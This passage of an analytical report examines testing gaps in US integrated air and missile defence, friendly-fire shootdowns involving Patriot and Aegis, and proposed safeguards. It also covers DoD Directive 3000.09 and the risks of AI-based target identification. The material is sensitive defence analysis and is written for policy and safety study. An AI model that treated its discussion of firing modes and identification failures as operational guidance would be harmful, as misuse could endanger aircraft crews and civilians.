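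1. realistic copies of current and emerging threats
2. accredited models that work together and have well-understood limits
3. cyber-attack
4. interoperability and engagement coordination
5. better test ranges and instruments

Interoperability and engagement coordination had also been on the list in fiscal 2022, so the problem has lasted through several rounds of tests.

The models still lack an accredited version of Patriot. In a 2020 ground test of Patriot launches using THAAD data, testers found the Army's new battalion simulation too immature to support an assessment. In 2022, the Army had not supplied enough evidence to accredit the simulation. In 2025, DOT&E again listed the lack of an accredited Patriot model among the significant gaps, along with the lack of models of the debris left after an interception.

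The gap also affects assessments of the whole network. In a simulated attack on all three layers, Patriot is often the last to shoot, and its behaviour depends on the tracks the other systems send it and the debris they create. DOT&E wrote in 2022 that a model's limitations may be minor when testers assess one system alone but "combine to create substantial impediments" at the level of the whole network. For example, a small error in how Patriot's model handles debris may not matter until simulated THAAD interceptions produce a large amount of it.

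The Missile Defense Agency had been developing a single digital simulation of the entire network, but it withdrew funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the network's effectiveness without such a tool.

Cyber tests have the same weakness. Testers have examined individual radars and command systems, but DOT&E says they have not rigorously tested the whole network under realistic conditions. An attacker who altered tracks in one system could mislead crews in another, and a test of the first system alone would not show how those crews would respond.

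Real attacks have provided some of the data missing from tests. The Missile Defense Agency analysed its systems' performance in combat during fiscal 2025, and DOT&E calls the work highly valuable for improving software and deciding what to test. But DOT&E says it has no access to the US Army's data on Patriot in Ukraine. On defence against regional missiles, it concludes overall only that the network has shown it can stop a small number of medium- or intermediate-range missiles and "representative raids" of short-range ones.

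### Testing the defence of Guam

The Aegis, THAAD, Patriot and shorter-range launchers planned for Guam will share an island about 50 kilometres long with an international airport and a large American air base. Their radars will cover overlapping parts of the sky. Radar interference, duplicated shots and the misidentification of friendly aircraft could therefore occur there together.

In the first missile-defence test from Guam, in December 2024, a land-based Aegis system with a new radar intercepted a medium-range ballistic missile. The test showed that one part of the defence could work on the island. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) says that the Aegis system needs further development and testing to connect it with the other parts of the defence.

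Some other parts have had trouble in their own tests. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* reports that the new Patriot radar is "not currently suitable" because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and pack away. The accreditation of the radar's simulation was also invalid, so the 2024 assessment could not show how well the radar works against ballistic missiles. The Army planned more tests in 2026, but no cyber tests, before sending two specially configured radars to Guam.

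The shorter-range launcher, which depends on IBCS, had similar problems in 2024. According to DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)*, the simulated interceptor failed to fly in most of the engagements that crews ordered. Testers cancelled a flight test with several targets, and communications between the launcher and the IBCS operations centre often failed. The two remaining live flight tests showed that the launcher could defeat some of its intended targets.

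In 2024, DOT&E expected the Army's 2026 test campaign to be the first chance to put several new radars and launchers on one IBCS network, and urged the Army to include the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency. By the following year the plan had narrowed. Testers would assess the Sentinel A4, a new radar for the shorter-range launcher, at the same time as the launcher but separately from it, so both could pass without a test of the link between them.

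DOT&E wants a mix of ground tests, digital models, tracking exercises and live interceptions for Guam. Tracking exercises may be the most cost-effective way to find misidentification, because they use no interceptors. Testers could switch on all the island's radars while airliners and military aircraft come and go, and look for ghost tracks, duplicate tracks and wrong labels. The office in charge of Guam's defence has already listed significant gaps in the data crews need on interoperability and engagement planning. DOT&E says it lacks much of the money and equipment for the tests that would fill those gaps.

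## Hazard analysis and proposed safeguards

A hazard analysis looks for the ways a system could cause harm, preferably before they appear in a test or a war. Nancy Leveson's school uses STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control instead of a chain of broken parts.

In STAMP, a controller may be a person, a computer or a headquarters. Each needs a goal, a way to act, feedback on the results, and a process model, which is a representation of the current state of whatever it controls. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, had a wrong process model when it treated a stray signal as a touchdown. Analysts arrange the controllers in levels, with instructions passing down and reports passing up, and look for places where a process model could differ from the actual state.

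### What the method found in the Tornado case

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis supervised by Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy (2013) applied the method to a Patriot battery's 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado. McCarthy examined what each of seven groups, from the battery's crew up to the combined headquarters in Qatar, was supposed to prevent, what it knew and why its decisions seemed reasonable.

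Five of the seven had apparently relied on IFF without enough feedback to know whether it was working. The table lists McCarthy's findings alongside feedback that could have corrected each belief.

| Group | What it apparently believed | Feedback that could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Encrypted IFF was enough to reveal a friendly aircraft | A data link to headquarters |
| Tornado crew | Their transponder was working | A cockpit warning for power failures |
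| Patriot battalion | An isolated battery could still recognise friends | A report of which IFF codes the battery held |
| RAF air wing | A check of one IFF mode before take-off was enough, and someone would report later faults | A radio challenge after take-off, with the result sent to the pilot |
| Combined headquarters | Checks on the ground kept IFF reliable | Results of challenges during flights |

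A British missile unit normally checked the IFF of aircraft leaving the base, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault, and nobody has publicly explained why. McCarthy also points out that the battalion could have told the battery by radio to narrow its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the crew could have typed in the change. The missing data link only made this harder. The Tornado's pilot was following the approved approach, staying high until close to the base and then diving. Planners had designed that approach without considering where the Patriots were.

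McCarthy drew on the published findings of the British and American inquiries, so the thesis adds few facts, but it shows how many people outside the battery could have interrupted the sequence of events. It is less helpful for setting priorities, because McCarthy finds some control missing at nearly every level, and with hindsight any missing control can look like a cause. For example, the thesis recommends criteria that are neither too broad nor too narrow but gives no way to determine how broad they should be.

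### Four questions about one order

STAMP analysts ask what would happen if each instruction were missing, wrong, mistimed or stopped too soon. McCarthy did not examine the Navy F/A-18 shot down eleven days after the Tornado, but the same questions apply to the order "Bring your launchers to ready", which preceded that launch.

| Question | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing? | A real missile is coming and nobody gives the order | The launchers stay on standby and the missile gets through |
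| Wrong? | The battery is in automatic mode and its computer has labelled a friendly aircraft or a false track as a missile | The battery fires at once |
| Mistimed? | The order comes too late, or before the crew has checked the track | There is no time to intercept, or no time to stop a wrongful shot |
| Stopped too soon? | The crew returns to standby after one interception, while a second missile is still coming | The second missile gets through |

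The order can also last too long. If the launchers stay ready in automatic mode after a false track disappears, the next false track can cause a launch without any new order.

The order's effect depends on the firing mode (semi-automatic or automatic), the computer's label (threat or no threat) and what is really there (a missile, a friendly aircraft or nothing), which gives 12 possible situations. Only two of them produce an immediate wrongful launch. In both, the system is in automatic mode and the computer has labelled a threat, but there is no missile. The officer giving the order cannot tell these two situations from the one in which a real missile is coming.

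Telling officers to order the launchers readied only when there is a real missile would achieve little. A rule about the mode would work better, because in semi-automatic mode that order never launches anything by itself. The rule should require the battery to switch to semi-automatic before readying its launchers, since a battery that readies them first may fire before it switches.

Software could also ask for confirmation whenever an order to get ready would cause an immediate launch, and name the track the battery would fire at. This would not slow other orders. Designers would still have to decide whether the battery should fire if nobody answers. Firing would protect the base but endanger aircraft.

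### What a safeguard can cost

*Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three risks in a defence system: harm it causes by accident, harm it is meant to cause an attacker, and harm from attacks it fails to stop. Engineers of civilian systems generally try to reduce accidental harm as far as they reasonably can. In air defence, a check that prevents accidental harm may take time and so let more attacks through.

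Suppose an extra check would prevent one shootdown of a two-seat aircraft during a war, but would lower the chance of stopping each enemy missile from 90% to 80%. If the enemy fires nine missiles, 0.9 more of them get through on average, and the check saves lives overall as long as each missile that gets through kills fewer than about 2.2 people on average. If the enemy fires 500 missiles, 50 more get through on average and the break-even point falls to 0.04 deaths per missile, so a check that saves lives against nine missiles could be a serious mistake against 500.

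Real commanders cannot make this calculation precisely because, as Braun and colleagues note, the harm from an enemy's future attacks is extremely hard to estimate. They also cite Koopman and Widen, who study automated cars and warn that a good overall balance can hide unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. A battery that saves hundreds of lives might still repeatedly misidentify jets on one approach path, and its overall record would not justify leaving that problem uncorrected.

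### Seven safeguards against three shootdowns

The next table gives rough judgements about whether each main proposal would have saved the aircraft in the two Patriot cases and the Gettysburg case.

| Safeguard | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better IFF | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| Shared tracks | Probably | Only with the jet's own position | Only with working software |
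| Safe return corridors | Probably | Doubtful | Possibly |
| More points to intervene | Possibly | Probably | Doubtful |
| Visible fault and mode status | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Agreed shooting responsibilities | No | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Limits on automatic mode by threat type | Doubtful | No | No |

Better IFF prevents the missing replies that make friendly aircraft look hostile. The evidence for it is strong because IFF failed in both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, and the Defense Science Board had found the same weakness in exercises. It would probably not have helped the F/A-18 if the computer was querying a false track where there was no aircraft to answer. McCarthy recommends checking every mode before take-off and challenging aircraft again whenever a new controller takes over. The person who checks the codes should not use the same list the ground crew loaded them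 from, because errors in that list would go unnoticed. More challenges also increase radio traffic, which overloaded transponders in some exercises.

Using two IFF modes at once can help, but only if crews accept a reply on either one. If each mode independently fails for 5% of friendly aircraft, one friendly aircraft in 400 goes unidentified under this rule, compared with almost one in ten if crews require both replies. Accepting either reply is risky when one mode is unencrypted, because an enemy may copy it. Neither rule helps if both modes share a power supply that fails, as probably happened on the Tornado.

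As in the earlier example based on the Gettysburg, the more reliable IFF is, the more strongly a crew will take a missing reply as a sign that an aircraft is hostile. With better IFF, crews would meet far fewer friendly aircraft that don't reply, but would be more likely to fire at each one, so aircraft with broken transponders need some other protection.

Shared tracks can tell an isolated crew about aircraft that it cannot identify alone, and the RAF inquiry thought this would have helped in the Tornado case. However, the crew would then depend on other units' labels, and the F/A-18 case shows that extra reports may only repeat an error. Displays that show where each report came from would reduce this danger, although a crew would need a moment to look. A voice link is a poor substitute for shared tracks. McCarthy judged that the relay through a neighbouring battery was too slow to have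 helped the Tornado's crew.

Safe return corridors prevent a different mistake, in which a friendly aircraft's flight path makes it look like a missile. Planners agree on routes, heights and speeds beforehand, and batteries hold fire or apply stricter firing rules inside the corridors. This takes the crew almost no time when deciding whether to fire, and it works even when a transponder or data link has failed. But pilots usually dive steeply towards a base to spend less time within range of guns and small missiles, and a gentler route may expose them. A damaged aircraft may be unable to follow the route, and an enemy may learn it. The Defense Science Board and McCarthy both recommend corridors, though neither measured how many mistakes they prevent.

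Adding points where operators can intervene would let them catch an error before launch or abort an interceptor afterwards, but the design of these points matters more than their number. Requiring approval delays every shot, even correct ones, while a stop button adds no delay unless someone presses it. Approval is therefore better suited to slow targets at long range than to ballistic missiles, where a stop button works better. The evidence on human intervention is mixed. Batteries that paused to check in 2003 spared friendly aircraft, but people approved both shots from the Gettysburg.

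Showing crews fault and mode status is the only proposal that would probably have helped in all three cases. A cockpit warning would have alerted the Tornado's crew that their transponder had failed. A display of each battery's mode could have shown the tactical director that readying the launchers would fire them. On the Gettysburg, a prominent IFF warning would have given the new watch a reason to distrust the absence of IFF replies. However, crews would then depend on status reports sent over a network that may also be failing. A display that keeps showing "semi-automatic" after the link has dropped is worse than a blank one, so the display also needs to show how old each status is. Too many warnings could also overwhelm crews. No published experiment has tested status displays across several air-defence units, so the proposal rests on past accidents rather than direct measurement of its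 benefit.

Agreeing in advance which unit shoots at which targets prevents two units from firing at one missile while another gets through. The usual method is to give each unit a sector or a type of target. This needs little communication, but it leaves a gap when a unit breaks down. If each of ten launchers covers one sector and has a 5% chance of being out of action, there is a 40% chance that at least one sector is uncovered. Giving each sector an independent backup with the same reliability cuts this to about 2.5%. To know when to take over, the backup needs either a status message or a fixed deadline after which it fires. Coordination should save interceptors, but without public firing logs nobody outside the armed forces can tell how many it saves in combat.

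One safeguard is to limit automatic mode by threat type, allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, where time is shortest, and requiring approval for everything else. This limit depends on the computer identifying the threat correctly. It would not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because the computer had labelled the aircraft a ballistic missile. A better rule might allow automatic fire only if a different kind of sensor also detects the launch, such as a satellite that senses its heat, which radar interference does not produce. But cloud may hide a small rocket from the satellite, and waiting for its report uses up some of the time that automatic fire is meant to save.

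### How much to connect, and what to keep apart

One argument for deeper integration is that an isolated battery with only one way to identify aircraft has no backup when that method fails, as happened with the Tornado. Integration also gives crews earlier warning, and they can use some of the extra time for checks. If a shared radar detects an aircraft two minutes sooner, a crew could have time to check by telephone. Missiles that get through also kill people, so a safety argument that counts only friendly fire would undervalue connections that help to stop attacks.

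The reason to keep some checks separate is the risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault both causes a mistake and disables the check meant to catch it. Suppose a network wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as hostile, and an independent check catches 90% of those mistakes. One aircraft in 100,000 then remains in danger. If a fifth of the network's mistakes instead come from faults that also disable the check, the rate rises to about one in 36,000. Even if the check caught every mistake from other causes, the rate would not fall below one in 50,000. Engineers would therefore gain more by separating the check from the network than by improving the check.

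The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Pooling data helps with finding a missile and guiding an interceptor, and adding sensors can often reduce errors in both tasks. But crews need at least one way to identify aircraft that does not depend on the same software. On a ship, this could be a simple display of raw IFF replies beside the merged picture. For a battery, it could be a printed list of return corridors and a direct line to air traffic control. These checks would be cheap, but crews would have to practise using them or they would soon stop being effective.

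Keeping the systems entirely separate would be a mistake, because crews would have to reconcile several screens themselves and would lose time in the attacks when they have the least time to respond. A reasonable compromise is to merge the data but keep one independent check for the decision that cannot be undone.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on such weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon has since finished it.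 The rules below are from the January 2023 text.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Patriot's automatic mode fits the supervised category, and its semi-automatic mode fits the semi-autonomous one. The crew of an Aegis ship can move its system between the two categories by switching a firing rule on or off.

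Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Air defences are largely exempt because the directive excludes supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they select equipment, not people, as targets. The exemption explicitly covers "networked defense", even when the weapon is not at the base it protects.

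The exemption covers only the senior review. Every system must still let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test each system realistically against an adapting enemy and train its operators. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and give "transparent feedback on system status". These requirements address the apparent confusion over firing modes in the F/A-18 case.

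The testing rules go further than the exemption might suggest. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. After a system has passed its first operational test, they must check that later changes have not weakened its safety features, and must identify any new "operating states". A change in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. Standby and ready are operating states, so a new way of moving from one to the other could fall under this rule.

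The directive does not specify how much "the system" includes. If each battery passes its tests and a software update then lets the batteries exchange labels, somebody has to decide whether to retest one battery or all of them together. Just Security makes the related point that linking weapons into a larger network strains rules written for the weapon itself. The directive could reasonably be read as requiring tests of the connected whole, but a programme office with little money could read it more narrowly.

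Congress has shown some interest in these gaps. Senator Gallego's office published questions to the defence secretary, including how the updated directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from attacking American personnel by mistake. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a law on notifying Congress of such waivers. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would also require reports of incidents involving autonomous weapons. Incident reports would be more useful than waiver notices for air defence, which seldom needs a waiver because it is already exempt from the review. Including near misses would make the reports more useful still.

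### When a trained model replaces fixed rules

Older air-defence software identifies objects with rules that engineers write, such as a range of speeds, heights and angles of descent. People can read these rules and find faults in them, as the RAF inquiry did when it found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that the Tornado had met them. A trained model learns from examples of missiles and aircraft. It can weigh many small differences at once, so it might have distinguished a diving Tornado from a missile better than the 2003 rules did. But it has no short list of criteria for an investigator to inspect, and it may do badly on cases that were rare in its training data, such as damaged aircraft or unusual landings.

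A model's confidence can also mislead a crew. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, and it correctly reports a 99% chance of a missile for a radar picture with odds of 99 to one in that data. In a sky with 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, roughly the ratio in the 2003 war, the same picture has odds of 99 to 4,000, or about a 2.4% chance of a missile. Engineers can correct for this if they know the ratio, but in war it may change within an hour. A fixed rule does not account for the ratio either, but it does not show the crew a misleading probability.

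Retraining creates a testing problem because a model that learns from new data may change its answers anywhere, including in cases it used to get right, whereas narrowing one written rule leaves most of the others unchanged. Ruling out an error rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a mistake, so a model retrained every month would need 10,000 test encounters a day. Replaying recorded flights could supply them cheaply, but would not show how crews react to the new labels or what the model does with an attack unlike any in the recordings. Sending the same update to every battery would also spread its mistakes to all of them on the same day.

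The Pentagon wants to adopt AI quickly. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a January 2026 memo promising an "AI-first" force and a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. That uncertainty is worrying because a new enemy drone or a radar upgrade can make a model's training data out of date.

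The survey is weak evidence about air defence because it covered ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and NPR names no air-defence system among them. The survey does show that officials cannot assume that monitoring will happen, even though the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it and Directive 3000.09 requires it for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Golden Dome, the missile shield for the United States that President Trump ordered in 2025, is meant to counter both long-range ballistic missiles and low-flying cruise missiles, and the two tasks carry different risks. A model that sorts warheads from decoys in space would encounter few friendly aircraft, so its main danger would be missing a warhead. A model that detects cruise missiles over American cities would also have to avoid mistaking any of the thousands of airliners that fly each day for a missile.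 Good performance on the first task would therefore be no reason to trust a model with the second.

Trained models may also enter air defence through planning software that recommends which battery should fire at which track. A battery counts as semi-autonomous if a person there still approves each shot. The directive does not cover the planner, because it applies only to weapons and the planner fires nothing. Yet a crew with 20 seconds to decide may do little more than accept the planner's recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating such a chain of software as itself a weapon system. This makes sense for connected air defences, because an error in the planner could reach every battery at once, and testing the batteries one by one would not reveal it.
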